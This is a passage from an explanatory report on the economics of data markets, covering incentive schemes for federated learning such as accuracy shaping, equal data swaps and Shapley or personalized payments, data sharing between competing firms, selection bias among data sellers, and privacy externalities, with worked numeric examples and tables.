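Suppose each of those 6,000 users loses between 0 and 5 per percentage point of accuracy. Together they lose about 15,000 per point, five times the buyer's 3,000. The table shows total benefit relative to nobody deleting data, using the illustrative accuracy curve from the previous section.

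| Rule | Data deleted | Total if users don't care about accuracy | Total if they do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uninformed quotation | 53% | 155,000 | 9,500 |
| Personal prices that cost the buyer least | 59% | 150,000 | −47,000 |
| Social optimum when users care about accuracy | 26% | 126,000 | 93,000 |

Users who care about accuracy delete about as much data as they would if they didn't, because one more record improves the model by an amount worth about 0.002 to the record's owner, while the quoted price ends at about 2.40. As a result, the group gets only about a tenth of the benefit it could have.

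The uninformed quotation still performs much better than personal pricing. Comparing only those two schemes would again make the buyer's ignorance look harmless, even though both schemes work badly for users. The near-zero result means that a buyer doesn't need users' private information when it buys data for its own purposes. Testing whether users get the accuracy they want requires a comparison with the social optimum.

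The score also depends on the starting point. If the buyer's costs were compared with what they would be if everyone deleted all their data, as in the extension, the quotation would score about 77% of the optimum instead of 10%, because most of the total would be the buyer's savings from not losing all the data.

Reaching the social optimum in this example would require paying users about 4.31 per record. At the optimum, the model has enough data that one more record is worth only 0.72 to the buyer, so someone else would have to pay the other 3.59.

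## Paying contributors with access to a better model

A coordinator that controls who can use the shared model can reward people for their data with accuracy instead of money, by giving them a better model than it gives people who supply little or nothing.

In *Mechanisms that Incentivize Data Sharing in Federated Learning*, Karimireddy, Guo and Jordan work out how much data such a coordinator can collect. User i collects m_i samples at a cost of c_i each, which may be effort, money or lost privacy. A model trained on m samples has accuracy a(m), with diminishing returns. Each user's payoff is the accuracy of the model she receives minus the cost of her samples. All samples come from the same distribution and are equally useful to everyone.

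### Ten users who get the full model unconditionally

Suppose there are ten users, a model trained on m samples has an error of 1/m, and each sample costs 0.0001. One more sample reduces the error by about 1/m², which equals the cost of a sample at m = 100, so a user working alone collects 100 samples. Her error is 0.01 and her samples cost 0.01, for a total of 0.02.

Now suppose a coordinator pools everyone's samples and gives all ten users the resulting model. Once the pool holds 100 samples, another one is worth less than 0.0001 to any user, so they stop collecting. Together they collect only as many samples as one user would have collected alone, so the shared model is no better than that user's own would have been.

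Karimireddy and colleagues prove this for users with different costs. The user with the lowest cost collects as much data as it would have alone, and the others collect nothing. As an example, they say that developers of self-driving cars would drive fewer test miles if a law made them share their data.

### Where the figure of 195 samples comes from

Accuracy shaping makes the model a user receives depend on what she contributes. Write m_i* for the amount she would collect alone. The coordinator then gives her a model with this accuracy:

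- a(m_i), if she supplies m_i* samples or fewer
- a(m_i*) + (c_i + ε)(m_i − m_i*), if she supplies more, until this reaches the accuracy of the model trained on everyone's data
- the full pooled accuracy from that point on

Here ε is a tiny bonus. For contributions up to m_i*, she gets only the accuracy her own data would give her. Each further sample earns her slightly more accuracy than it costs, so she keeps contributing until the coordinator has no more accurate model to give her.

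In the example, the reward line starts at 100 samples and an accuracy of 0.99, and rises by 0.0001 per sample if the bonus is negligible. If all ten users supply m samples, the pooled model has an accuracy of 1 − 1/(10m). The two meet when

0.99 + 0.0001(m − 100) = 1 − 1/(10m)

This simplifies to m² − 200m + 1,000 = 0, so m = 100 + √9,000, or about 195. (The other solution is about 5, where the reward line doesn't apply.) The group collects 1,949 samples instead of 100, and everyone's error falls from 1% to 0.05%. With n users, each supplies 100(1 + √(1 − 1/n)) samples, which is 171 for two users and never more than 200.

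Karimireddy and colleagues prove that this equilibrium is unique and that no other scheme collects more data without leaving some users worse off than if they worked alone. The coordinator must know each user's cost or be able to verify it.

A simpler rule would give the full model to anyone who supplies 195 samples and nothing extra to anyone else. That rule could collect the same amount of data, but it would also have an equilibrium in which nobody joins, since the first person to join would find no one else's data in the pool. With the sloping reward, a user whose nine colleagues supply only 100 samples each still does best by supplying about 191.

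### The users gain almost nothing

At 195 samples, a user's error is 0.0005 and her samples cost 0.0195, so her total is 0.02, the same as when she worked alone. In general, accuracy shaping converts the whole benefit of cooperation into more data. The average user's total was only 0.011 under unconditional sharing, so the ten users would prefer that arrangement, in which they free-ride on one another.

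The social optimum for the ten users is 316 samples, or about 32 each, with a total of 0.0063 per user. Accuracy shaping collects six times as many samples. Karimireddy and colleagues defend this by arguing that the extra data also benefits people outside the group, such as those who would ride in the safer cars.

A coordinator who cared only about the ten users could require 32 samples for access to the full model. Everyone could accept, because a user who refused would be back to a total of 0.02. In the noise-adding game, the minimum precision couldn't be set at the optimum, because people who refused it could still use the model.

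Accuracy shaping can also get users to collect data when none of them would do so alone. Suppose the error with m samples is 100/m, a model with zero accuracy is worthless, and each sample costs 0.005. A lone user loses money however much data she collects, so she collects none, and unconditional sharing doesn't change that. With accuracy shaping, ten users can each supply 189 samples and get a model that is 94.7% accurate. Collecting nothing is still an equilibrium, so the coordinator may have to start the pool with its own data.

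### When the coordinator carries out the threat

If everyone responds as the theory predicts, all ten users get the full model and the coordinator never has to degrade it. But whenever the coordinator carries out its threat to degrade the model, it wastes accuracy. If one user supplies only 150 samples, for example, she gets a model with an error of 0.5%, although the coordinator has one with an error of 0.05% and could give it to her for free.

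This happens routinely when the coordinator doesn't know users' costs. Suppose each user is equally likely to have a cost of 0.0001 or 0.0004 per sample, and only she knows which. A high-cost user working alone would collect 50 samples and have an error of 2%. If the coordinator could verify her cost, it could ask her for about 98 samples in return for the full model. If it made the same offer without being able to verify costs, low-cost users would claim to have high costs and supply 98 samples instead of more than 190.

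To prevent this, when costs are unknown, the scheme makes the high-cost offer unattractive. A high-cost user supplies 67 samples and gets a model with an error of 1.3%. If five of the ten users have high costs, the pooled model's error is 0.08%, so half the group permanently uses a much worse model than the coordinator has.

*Towards Realistic Mechanisms That Incentivize Federated Participation and Contribution* (Bornstein, Bedi and colleagues, 2023) extends accuracy shaping to federated learning among users whose data differs, and adds a money reward from the server. It drops the assumption that each percentage point of accuracy is worth the same, since going from 98% to 99% probably matters more than from 48% to 49%. To degrade a model, it suggests adding noise or training the model further on a skewed subset of the data. The scheme requires the pooled model to be at least as accurate for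 every user as her own model, which can fail when one user's data is very unlike the rest.

In tests with 16 simulated devices on MNIST and CIFAR-10, the scheme collected more than 10,000 times as much data as a version in which users value accuracy linearly. Much of that gap comes from how the simulated users value accuracy. Under the formula Bornstein and colleagues recommend, a 98% accurate model is worth 2,499 and a 99% accurate one is worth 9,999, so users collect far more data even when they work alone.

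### Swapping equal amounts

Hospitals and research groups often can't sell data, but they may be able to swap it. *Fair Data-Exchange Mechanisms* proposes a contract in which each pair of members swaps as many samples as the smaller collection holds. If one member has 50 samples and another has 1,000, each gives the other 50. Members train their own models, so nobody has to degrade a shared one.

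In the ten-user example, suppose everyone collects the same amount. A user who collects one sample fewer loses access to ten samples, her own and one from each of the other nine users, so she has no reason to cut back as long as the total is at most 316. If she collects more than the others, they give her no extra samples in return, so she does that only if the total is below 100. Any equal contribution between 10 and 32 samples per user is therefore an equilibrium. The highest is the social optimum, and the lowest gives the same total as unconditional sharing.

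The paper proves that an equilibrium always exists and that every member does at least as well in the largest equilibrium as in any other. Under the contract, no other set of collection amounts would make one member better off than in the largest equilibrium without hurting another. The proofs assume a constant cost per sample and diminishing returns, though costs and benefits can differ between members.

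The members' choices look like substitutes or complements depending on the measure. A member who wants ten samples in total collects ten if her partner collects none, but only five if her partner collects five, so the amounts collected are substitutes. The choices are complements when measured by the total data each member ends up with, and the existence proof relies on this.

To reach the largest equilibrium, a coordinator can ask members for their costs and benefits and recommend how much data each should supply. Answering honestly is an equilibrium if the coordinator can cut off anyone who supplies less than recommended and give no credit for anything extra. Without that power, a member can gain by understating how much data she is willing to collect. The coordinator then asks others for more, and she collects more herself to swap for their data.

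The contract still wastes data when members are unequal. The member with 50 samples could use the other 950 without harming anyone, but the contract withholds them to preserve the incentive to collect. If some pairs can't swap, for example because the law forbids it, a member can also end up worse off when someone she doesn't trade with collects more, because their common partner may respond by collecting less.

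### Payments when users' data differ

Swapping data one for one makes less sense when one user's data is more useful than another's. *Understanding Federated Learning Through the Lens of Mechanism Design* (Alkarmi, Chen and Liu, 2026) compares two payment schemes for this case. Each user's accuracy depends on a weighted sum of everyone's data, where the weight w_ij measures how useful user j's data is to user i. Users who don't take part can only train on their own data. In both schemes the payments sum to zero, so users pay one another and the coordinator needs no budget.

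One scheme uses the Shapley value, a standard way to divide a joint gain. If users joined one at a time, a user's Shapley value would be the increase in everyone's combined accuracy when she joined, averaged over all possible orders. The scheme pays her this value minus the accuracy she already gets from the model.

The other scheme uses personalized prices. Each user pays for other people's data at a price equal to what one more sample would be worth to her, and each contributor receives what the others pay for her data. Users propose contributions and prices, and the rules prevent each user from influencing the prices she faces.

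Alkarmi and colleagues prove that personalized prices lead to the social optimum, while Shapley payments never do if every user contributes some but not all of her data. Shapley payments make at least one user contribute too much because they reward her partly for what her data would have added to a nearly empty pool, where each sample is worth far more than in the actual pool.

The running example almost fits their accuracy formula, so we can compare all the schemes for ten identical users. Total cost includes every user's error and every sample collected.

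| Arrangement | Samples per user | Error | Total cost to the ten users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone works alone | 100 | 1% | 0.200 |
| Full model for everyone | 10 on average | 1% | 0.110 |
| Accuracy shaping | 195 | 0.05% | 0.200 |
| Equal swaps, best equilibrium | 32 | 0.32% | 0.063 |
| Shapley payments | 124 | 0.08% | 0.132 |
| Personalized prices | 32 | 0.32% | 0.063 |

Both payment schemes leave everyone at least as well off as working alone when users are identical, but when their data differs, Shapley payments can leave a user worse off, which gives her a reason to leave. Suppose one of three users can learn from the others' data, but hers is useless to them. If she joins first, her data raises her own accuracy from zero to about 99%. If she joins second or third, it adds almost nothing, because the others' data has already given her an accurate model. Her Shapley value is therefore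 about a third, less than the payoff of 0.98 she could get alone.

Alkarmi and colleagues prove that personalized prices avoid this problem as long as nobody's data harms anyone else, at least three users benefit from each person's data, and everyone contributes an intermediate amount. A user with an accurate model pays little for more data because it is worth little to her. The drawback is that rewards no longer match contributions. In one simulation with three users, one received 39% more than her Shapley value and another received 20% less than hers.

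If a user's data makes the model worse for others on balance, personalized prices charge her for that harm, and she does better by leaving. Shapley payments may keep her from leaving if the others' data also harms her, because they compensate her for the harm she suffers.

The researchers also trained real models on MNIST with three users who each held 400 similar images. When samples were cheap, the schemes performed about equally well. When samples cost ten times as much, under Shapley payments some users did better by leaving, and personalized prices gave the higher total benefit. By the paper's theorem, users with such similar data should not have wanted to leave, but the theorem assumes a particular accuracy formula that the trained models evidently didn't follow closely enough.

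### Checking what people contribute

All these schemes reward data, so they also reward fake data. In the accuracy-shaping example, a user who invents 195 samples saves 0.0195, nearly all of her total cost, and still gets the full model. The fake samples also go into everyone else's training data. Karimireddy and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme would need a way to verify data. Verifying data is harder in federated learning, where the coordinator never sees it. In Bornstein and colleagues' scheme, each device simply reports how many samples it uses.

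A coordinator could instead measure how much each user improves the model, but this takes a lot of computation and is unreliable. *Rewarding the Heroes* (2026) notes that an exact Shapley value requires evaluating every possible subset of users, which becomes impractical above about 20 users, where there are already more than a million subsets. Approximations need less computation, but *FedRandom* (Geimer, Fiz Pontiveros and State, 2026) points out that estimates of the same user's contribution can vary considerably with the method used to combine users' updates. The paper's correction made the estimates more stable in over 90% of the cases tested, but brought them closer to the true values by more than a third in only half.

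### When one member's accuracy harms another

Unlike the participants in the examples so far, competing firms mind if someone else gets a better model, because a rival could use it to take their customers. *Pareto-Optimal and Strategyproof Data-Sharing Between Competitors* (Colin-Mourre, Garrido-Lucero and Loiseau, 2026) models a firm's profit as its market share times its precision, the chance that a customer who visits accepts its offer. Market share is proportional to precision raised to the power r, where r measures how sensitive customers are to quality.

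Suppose r is 1, a firm with n records has a precision of n/(n + 100), and two firms have 300 and 100 records. Their precisions are 0.75 and 0.50, so the large firm gets 60% of customers. If they share all their records, both reach 0.80 and split the market equally. The small firm's profit doubles from 0.20 to 0.40, but the large firm's falls from 0.45 to 0.40, so the large firm refuses to share.

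Colin-Mourre and colleagues propose solving this by raising every firm's precision by the same proportion. The large firm gets all of the small firm's 100 records and improves to 0.80, a gain of 6.7%. The small firm is then allowed to improve to 0.533, which takes only 14 of the large firm's 300 records. Market shares don't change, and both profits rise by 6.7%.

They prove that an arrangement is Pareto-optimal, meaning that no firm can gain without another losing, exactly when at least one firm receives all the data. Their contract meets this condition because the largest firm gets all the data. If precision has diminishing returns, no firm gains by hiding records. For example, if the large firm declares only 200 of its 300 records, it still ends up with 400 in total, but the small firm gets 29 records instead of 14 because its rival appears to have less data.

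The contract is much better for the large firm than for customers. The chance that a customer finds an offer she accepts rises from 65% to 69%, but full sharing would raise it to 80%. The other 286 records could improve the small firm's model at no cost, but they are withheld under the contract to protect the large firm's market share.

Colin-Mourre and colleagues tested the contract on hotel bookings from the travel site Expedia. They trained models to predict which of 100 types of hotel a customer would book, and divided 20,000 records among two to ten simulated firms. Profits rose by 8% to 68%, and rose most when prediction was hard and the firms were similar in size. The measured precision curves didn't always show diminishing returns, but a single firm could still gain at most 0.04% by hiding data. When two firms hid data at once, the gain reached 1.4%.

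Some firms may leave a contract that benefits every firm if they would do better by leaving together. In *The Stability of Data Exchange in Competitive Markets*, Tang, Ray Chaudhury and colleagues (2026) call an exchange stable if no group of firms can leave, share data only among themselves and all gain market share, even if the remaining firms respond by pooling all their data. They prove that a stable exchange always exists when every customer picks the most accurate firm and ties split the market equally.

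With three identical firms, for example, two can share all their data with each other and exclude the third, and each of the two gets half the market. The third firm can't break up the pair, because if it helped one of them overtake the other, that firm would take the whole market and leave the third with nothing.

Such exchanges can become unstable when less accurate firms also keep some customers. The excluded firm can then offer one of the pair all its data in return for a little of that firm's data. Both gain, because the partner becomes the most accurate firm and the excluded firm wins some customers. Tang and colleagues prove that in a simple symmetric market of this kind, no exchange among three or more firms is stable. If three firms share everything, two of them can exclude the third and each raise their market share from a third to a half. The increase is this large because, in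 the theorem, a firm's own data adds nothing to its accuracy. If it counted as much as a partner's data, and market share were proportional to accuracy, the two firms' shares would rise only to 40% each.

Stability returns if any group that leaves must split its revenue equally. In a simulation based on California house prices, a simple search found a stable exchange in all 30 markets tested, but only when customers always chose the most accurate firm.

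Equal percentage gains don't prevent this kind of exit. Suppose three firms have 100 records each and the same precision curve as before. Full sharing gives each a profit of 0.25. If two of them exclude the third, those two each earn 0.242 when r is 1, so they stay, and 0.260 when r is 2, so they leave. A higher r means customers are more sensitive to accuracy, so a firm gains more from keeping a rival's model poor.

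Lower prices can also discourage firms from sharing data. Tong and Manea (2026), in *Data Sharing and Competition in Learning-by-Deploying Industries*, study firms whose machines, such as warehouse robots, generate training data as they work. At fixed prices, two firms gain by pooling this data, although each still deploys too few machines early on because it ignores how much its data helps the other. If prices respond to supply, pooling raises both firms' output, which lowers the price. Stronger competition then shrinks the firms' gain from sharing and can turn it into a loss, even though customers benefit from the lower price.

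### Models that are hard to withhold

Paying contributors with a more accurate model works only if the coordinator can withhold the full model from people who haven't earned it. Alkarmi and colleagues assume it can, while *Incentives in Federated Learning with Heterogeneous Agents* (2025) treats a jointly trained model as non-excludable.

Training can give contributors a better model than the one they are meant to receive. In Bornstein and colleagues' algorithm, the server sends the current shared model to every device in each round and degrades only the version it hands out at the end. A device could keep its copy from the last round, which is almost as good as the finished model. In the 2022 scheme, users send their data to the coordinator, which trains the model itself. This avoids the problem, but users give up the privacy that federated learning offers.

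For a public service, reserving the better model for contributors may be impossible or unacceptable. A mobile network that forecasts traffic better improves service for every customer in the area, including those who withheld their usage logs. A hospital could give less accurate diagnoses to patients who withheld their records, but it would be harming them to preserve the incentive to share data. The threat of worse care might also undermine patients' consent under the GDPR.

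## When the people who sell are not typical of the people served

When the people who sell their data differ from the people the model serves, even an accurate record can make the model worse. Suppose a clinic wants to know the average number of visits its 200 patients make per year. The 100 younger patients make none and the 100 older patients make 10 each, so the true average is 5. All the younger patients sell their data, but only half of the older ones do. The clinic averages the 150 records and gets 500/150, or about 3.33.

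If one more older patient sold data, the estimate would improve to 510/151, or 3.38. If a younger patient withdrew her record instead, it would improve to 500/149, or 3.36. The last younger patient to sell therefore made the model worse for everyone, although nothing was wrong with her data.

A sale by a younger patient does harm whenever at least as many younger patients as older ones have already sold their data. If older patients were over-represented, their sales would do harm instead.

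Extra records also reduce random error, which can outweigh the added bias. If visits vary around each group's average with variance σ², the expected squared error is the squared bias plus σ²/150. The hundredth younger patient's record adds 0.074 to the squared bias and reduces the random error by σ²/22,350, so it improves the estimate only if the standard deviation σ is more than about 41 visits, four times the gap between the groups.

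### What reweighting can repair

The clinic can correct the estimate by weighting each record by one divided by its group's participation rate. Younger patients' records then count once and older patients' records count twice, which gives

(100 × 0 + 50 × 2 × 10) / (100 + 50 × 2) = 5

With these weights, every sale helps again. Another older patient's record would reduce the random error about four times as much as the last younger patient's did, so the clinic now has a reason to pay older patients more.

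The clinic must know which group each seller belongs to and how many people are in each group, including those who didn't sell. The sellers in each group must also resemble the non-sellers, which is much harder to check. Suppose half of the older patients make 8 visits and the other half make 12, but only those who make 8 visits sell their data. The weighted estimate is then 4, which is too low even though the weights are right.

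Reweighting also reduces precision. The 150 weighted records are only as precise as 133 equally weighted ones. If only five older patients sold, each of their records would count 20 times, and the 105 records would be as precise as 19 equally weighted ones. If no older patients sold, no weights could correct the estimate.

### Why the most valuable record can fetch the lowest price

Charlson (2022), in *Digital gold?*, studies a provider that tailors a service, such as medical treatment, to each person. The provider pays some people for their data and uses that data to predict what the others need. It knows how everyone's characteristics are correlated and accounts for who is missing, so an extra sale never makes its predictions worse on average. But the predictions are less accurate for some groups than for others.

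Each person loses τ times the squared error in the provider's prediction about her. A seller also bears a cost c_i, such as her time or the difficulty of taking part in a second language. Once she sells, the provider's prediction about her is exact, so the lowest price she will accept is

p_i = c_i − τ × (squared error about her if she withheld)

The provider makes take-it-or-leave-it offers, so it pays a user the lowest price she will accept. It would pay at most the total reduction in error that her record brings, both for her and for everyone who hasn't sold. A record is therefore most valuable to the provider when its owner resembles many non-sellers.

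Suppose everyone's characteristic has a variance of 1, τ is 0.25, and Lea, Max and Ned each have a cost of 0.5. Lea's characteristic has a correlation of 0.5 with that of each of four people whose costs are too high for them to sell. Her record removes an error of 1 about herself and 0.25 about each of the four, so it is worth 2. Max and Ned are brothers whose characteristics have a correlation of 0.7. When one of them sells, the remaining error about the other is 0.51, so the other's record is then worth only 0.51.

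The provider pays Lea 0.25 and each brother 0.37. Lea's record is worth about four times as much as either brother's, but she accepts less because she would get poor service if she withheld it, while each brother would still get fairly good service from the other's data. In Charlson's own example, the most valuable of four sellers also gets the lowest price.

How well a person represents non-sellers affects whether the provider buys her data, but doesn't raise the price she gets. Competition between intermediaries doesn't change this, because two that held the same record would undercut each other until its resale price was zero, so in equilibrium only one of them buys it. That intermediary could resell Lea's record for 2 and still pay her 0.25.

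Prices differ between groups when the groups' costs differ. Charlson cites a standard psychological survey for which black men were paid about twice as much as white women.

### Less accurate service for high-cost and minority groups

Charlson finds that a high price doesn't make up for worse service. To see why, suppose each person's characteristic is her group's average plus an individual difference, and each part has a variance of 1. If k members of a group sell, the squared error about each non-seller is 1 + 1/(k + 1). Counting both errors and payments, the provider does best when √((n + 1)/(c − 1 − τ)) − 1 members of a group of n people sell. The table applies this formula to three unrelated groups, with τ again at 0.25.

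| Group | Members | Cost of taking part | Sellers | Price per record | Squared error per non-seller |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical | 99 | 2.25 | 9 | 1.97 | 1.1 |
| High-cost | 99 | 5.25 | 4 | 4.94 | 1.2 |
| Minority | 24 | 2.25 | 4 | 1.94 | 1.2 |

The provider buys few records from the high-cost group because each is expensive, and few from the minority because each improves the service for fewer people. Sellers in the high-cost group get two and a half times the price that typical sellers get but end up worse off, with a payoff after costs of −0.31 compared with −0.28.

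A provider that bought the 17 cheapest records would take none from the high-cost group, and the error for everyone in that group would rise to 2. People ask for less when the provider knows little about them, because they have more to gain from accurate service, but in the table this lowers the high-cost group's price by only about 0.03 relative to the typical group's, while the difference in costs is 3.

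Charlson proves that a high-cost group gets less accurate service on average than a group of the same size whose data is at least as informative. The minority result requires the stronger assumption that, once the provider knows everyone else's data, one minority member's record predicts another's no better than it would in the majority. The example in the table violates this assumption, and its correlations are stronger than Charlson allows. The minority's non-sellers still get worse service than the typical group's, but a larger share of the minority sells, so the average error across sellers and non-sellers is 1.0 in both groups.

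### Privacy rules and targeted subsidies

Charlson considers an extreme privacy rule under which the provider can learn about a person only from her own data. In the example, the rule removes the inequality by lowering everyone's payoff to −0.50, from between −0.28 and −0.31. This result assumes that people want the provider to predict their needs accurately.

The provider can no longer rely on a few people's records, so it buys from everyone in the typical and minority groups and from nobody in the high-cost group. The service is still not equally accurate for everyone. The sellers get perfect predictions, but the provider lowers the price it pays them until they are no better off than if they had withheld their data.

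A subsidy can raise total consumer surplus and still widen inequality. In Charlson's version, a planner buys more data and gives it to the provider. Suppose the planner has 12 to spend on helping the high-cost group. A record from that group costs 6 and benefits the group by 1. A record from a low-cost group costs 2 and benefits its own group by 1. It also benefits the high-cost group by 0.5, because the groups' characteristics are correlated.

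Buying two high-cost records would give the high-cost group a benefit of 2. Buying six low-cost records would give the high-cost group a benefit of 3 and the low-cost group a benefit of 6. A planner who wants to help the high-cost group as much as possible would therefore buy the low-cost records, even though this widens the gap between the groups.

### Selecting expensive sellers less often

Charlson's provider knows how people's data is related. Liao, Su and colleagues (2021), in *The Privacy Paradox and Optimal Bias-Variance Trade-offs in Data Acquisition*, design a mechanism for a buyer that doesn't know whether people with high privacy costs have different data from everyone else. The buyer wants to estimate an average, such as the share of a health platform's users who are overweight. It can verify the data and knows how common each level of cost is. The mechanism works as follows:

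1. The buyer publishes a menu that gives a payment and a probability of selection for each cost a person might report.
2. People decide whether to join the platform, and those who join report their costs.
3. The buyer selects joiners with the probabilities in the menu, pays them and collects their data.
4. It weights each record by one divided by its owner's probability of selection.

The buyer is less likely to select people who report higher costs, and the payments make honest reporting the best choice for each person who joins. Because the buyer sets the selection probabilities, it doesn't need to estimate them to get the weights right.

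As on Sen and colleagues' platform, whether a person joins depends on how many others do. Here, other people's data may also reveal something about her even if she stays out. A participation rate is an equilibrium if exactly that share of people would join when they expect that rate. In each group, people join if their costs are below some threshold. The weights correct for unequal selection among joiners, but not for people who never join.

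To limit the damage, Liao and colleagues plan for the worst possible link between cost and data, assuming only that people with higher costs are at least as likely to have the trait. If a share θ of people join and a fraction m of them have the trait, the bias is largest when everyone who stayed out has it:

worst-case bias = (1 − θ)(1 − m)

For example, if 80% of users join and 30% of those who join are overweight, the true rate could be as high as 44%, a bias of 14 percentage points.

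The buyer chooses the menu to minimize the worst-case value of γ × variance + (1 − γ) × bias, where γ is the weight on variance. Its expected payments must stay within a fixed budget. Selecting more of the joiners reduces the variance, while attracting people with higher costs reduces the bias, and both use up the budget. Even a small budget can pay for an unbiased estimate, because the buyer can persuade everyone to join and then select only a few.

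For a given participation rate, the best probability of selection is

A(c) = η/√φ(c)

where η depends on the budget. If the budget is large enough, the cheapest sellers all have the same probability instead. The virtual cost φ(c) is what it really costs the buyer to select a person with cost c, including the extra it must pay people with lower costs so that they don't claim to have a cost of c. The square root appears because spending on a person is proportional to φA, while her contribution to the variance is proportional to 1/A. If one person's virtual cost is four times another's, the buyer selects her half as often and counts her record twice as much.

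### What the cheapest sellers leave out

Suppose 1,000 people have costs spread evenly from 1 to 3, and the buyer has a budget of 300. The chance of having the trait rises evenly from 0% for the person with the lowest cost to 100% for the person with the highest, so the true rate is 50%. If we ignore leakage and any benefit from joining, a person with cost c has a virtual cost of 2c − 1. The table compares four ways to spend the budget.

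| Rule | Records bought | Average estimate | Typical random error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay 1.42 to anyone who will sell | 211 | 11% | 2.1 points |
| Best menu, without the costliest 20% of people | 124 | 40% | 4.6 points |
| Best menu, everyone joins | 109 | 50% | 4.9 points |
| Offer 3 to a random tenth of people | 100 | 50% | 5.0 points |

Buying from the cheapest sellers gets the buyer about twice as many records as the unbiased rules do, but a very poor estimate. With a million people and a proportionally larger budget, the random error would almost disappear, but the estimate would still be 11%.

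Leaving out the fifth of people whose data costs the most gets the buyer only 15 more records than having everyone join, but it shifts the estimate by 10 points. Liao and colleagues prove that having everyone join is best for a buyer with a small budget under certain conditions, such as when the platform becomes useful enough as more people join.

The random offer does almost as well as the best menu, and to use it the buyer needs to know only the highest cost. In this example, most of the benefit comes from including expensive sellers at all, and very little from fine-tuning their chances of selection. The table's random errors assume that the buyer divides by the total weight of its records. Liao and colleagues divide by the number of joiners, which would raise the random error to about 7 points for both unbiased rules.

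### Who sells their data cheaply

In *Choice Architecture, Privacy Valuations, and Selection Bias in Consumer Data*, Lin and Strulov-Shlain (2024) asked 5,028 Facebook users for the lowest price at which they would share five kinds of data, such as their posts and lists of friends. Each participant had a 2% chance of a real exchange at a random price, which gave them a reason to answer honestly. The people who asked for less were generally younger, poorer and less educated, and clicked on more advertisements.

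The researchers also varied how they asked. Showing prices from $0 to $50 instead of $50 to $100 lowered the amount people asked for by 37%. Preselecting "yes" instead of "no" lowered it by 22%. The lower price range had the largest effect on people who already asked for little, so the design that collects the most data can make these people even more over-represented.

Lin and Strulov-Shlain used the answers to simulate purchases at prices from $25 to $90. At a typical price, switching from the design that collected the most data to the one with the most representative sellers reduced the imbalance by 4.8% for every 1% of records lost. Raising the price by 1% typically reduced the imbalance by 1.4%, because it brought in people who valued their privacy more. The researchers measured imbalance in characteristics such as age and income, so the results don't show how inaccurate a model trained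 on the data would be.

In one cited case, large but unrepresentative surveys overestimated COVID-19 vaccine uptake by 14 to 17 percentage points compared with a small representative sample.

Paying more doesn't always make a sample more representative. Dutz, Huitfeldt and colleagues (2021), in *Selection in Surveys*, studied a Norwegian survey about the effects of the 2020 lockdown on work. The survey offered people randomly chosen payments to take part, and official records showed how participants differed from non-participants. Higher payments increased participation, but the extra participants differed from non-participants even more than those who took part for less money did.

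Reweighting by observed characteristics did little to correct the bias, and some widely used methods made it worse. Like the older patients who make 8 or 12 visits, people with similar observed characteristics still differed in ways that biased the results.

Dutz and colleagues found evidence of two kinds of non-participants. Some saw the invitation and declined because the payment was too low, while others never saw it. The two kinds differed from participants in opposite directions, so paying more and sending reminders changed the sample in opposite directions. A statistical model that separated the two kinds came closer to the official figures than existing methods did.

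A data buyer can test for bias by offering randomly chosen prices to similar people. If the people who sell at a high price have different data on average from those who sell at a low one, the decision to sell is related to the data, so the buyer can't assume its sellers are typical.

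## When a more accurate model harms the people it describes

So far, this report has mostly covered cases where users gain when a buyer's estimates improve. But an insurer may use an accurate prediction to raise a person's premium, and a shop may use one to charge her the most she would pay. She would then prefer a poor estimate, and other people harm her when they sell data that improves it. If enough users are in this position, people sell too much data instead of too little.

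Acemoglu and colleagues give the Cambridge Analytica scandal as an example. About 270,000 Facebook users installed an app that mapped their personality traits. The company used their data to infer valuable information about more than 50 million people, or roughly 185 for each person who installed the app.

### Two records for less than the price of one

In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, a buyer estimates a characteristic of each user, such as her health risk. Leaked information is the reduction in the squared error of that estimate. Each unit is worth 1 to the buyer and lowers the user's payoff by v. As in Charlson's model, the buyer pays each seller the least she will accept.

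Suppose that before the buyer has any data, its error is 1 about Olga and 1 about Pia. Their characteristics have a correlation of r, and each woman's record reveals her own characteristic exactly. Olga values her privacy at v per unit of error. If Pia withholds her record, Olga's record would cut the error about Olga from 1 to 0, so she asks for v. If Pia sells, her record alone cuts that error to 1 − r². Olga's record would then remove only the remaining 1 − r², so she accepts v(1 − r²).

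With a correlation of 0.9, each woman accepts 0.19v if the other sells. The buyer therefore gets both records for 0.38v, while one record alone would cost v. Buying both records is cheaper than buying one whenever the correlation is above about 0.71.

Acemoglu and colleagues use noisy records, which weakens the effect. Liang (2022), in *Information and Learning in Economic Theory*, works through their version, in which the noise varies as much as the characteristic itself. One record alone costs v/2, and when both users sell, each gets

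v(2 − r²)² / (2(4 − r²))

At a correlation of 0.9, buying both records costs 0.22v each, or 0.44v in total. Buying both costs less than buying one alone only if the correlation is above about 0.85.

These prices depend on what users expect. Olga turns down 0.19v if she thinks Pia will withhold, and Pia does the same if she thinks Olga will. Acemoglu and colleagues assume that the buyer gets the outcome it prefers. A buyer who can't count on that could pay Olga the full v first and then offer Pia 0.19v, for a total of 1.19v. *The Economics of Social Data* calls this approach "divide and conquer" and shows that its extra cost per person approaches zero as the market grows.

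### Why a low price doesn't mean people care little about privacy

Suppose v is 3 for both Olga and Pia. Each sells her data for 0.57 and loses 3 in privacy. The buyer pays 1.14 for information worth 2, so it gains 0.86, while the two women together lose 4.86. If they had bargained as a pair, they would have refused anything below 6, and the buyer would not have bought the data.

The sale benefits the group only if v is below 1, but it goes ahead at any v up to about 5.3. Olga's price of 0.57 measures only what she has left to lose once Pia has sold, not how much she values her privacy overall. Surveys that ask people for their lowest price have the same problem if the buyer already has other people's data.

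You can't tell from a price of zero whether the buyer's knowledge hurts or helps consumers. Ichihashi (2021), in *The Economics of Data Externalities*, calls data perfectly substitutable when each person's record adds nothing to what everyone else's records reveal. In that case, if the buyer's knowledge harms consumers, each of them gives up her record for nothing, because withholding it wouldn't protect her. If the knowledge helps them, the buyer would like to charge them for collecting their data, but nobody will pay to add a record that makes no difference, so the price is again zero.

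The opposite case is perfectly complementary data, which is useless if any one record is missing. For example, a platform that predicts whether a buyer and a seller suit each other may learn nothing from either one's tastes alone. Each person can then demand full compensation for the harm the complete dataset would do her. How much people are paid for their data therefore depends heavily on whether their records are substitutes or complements, even when the platform learns the same things.

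### When closing the market would help

The damage can be greatest when people value privacy differently. Suppose v is 0.5 for Olga and 5 for Pia, and the correlation is still 0.9. The buyer pays Olga 0.5 for her record. It doesn't buy Pia's, because she would want 0.95 and her record would save the buyer only about 0.6, mostly by lowering Olga's price.

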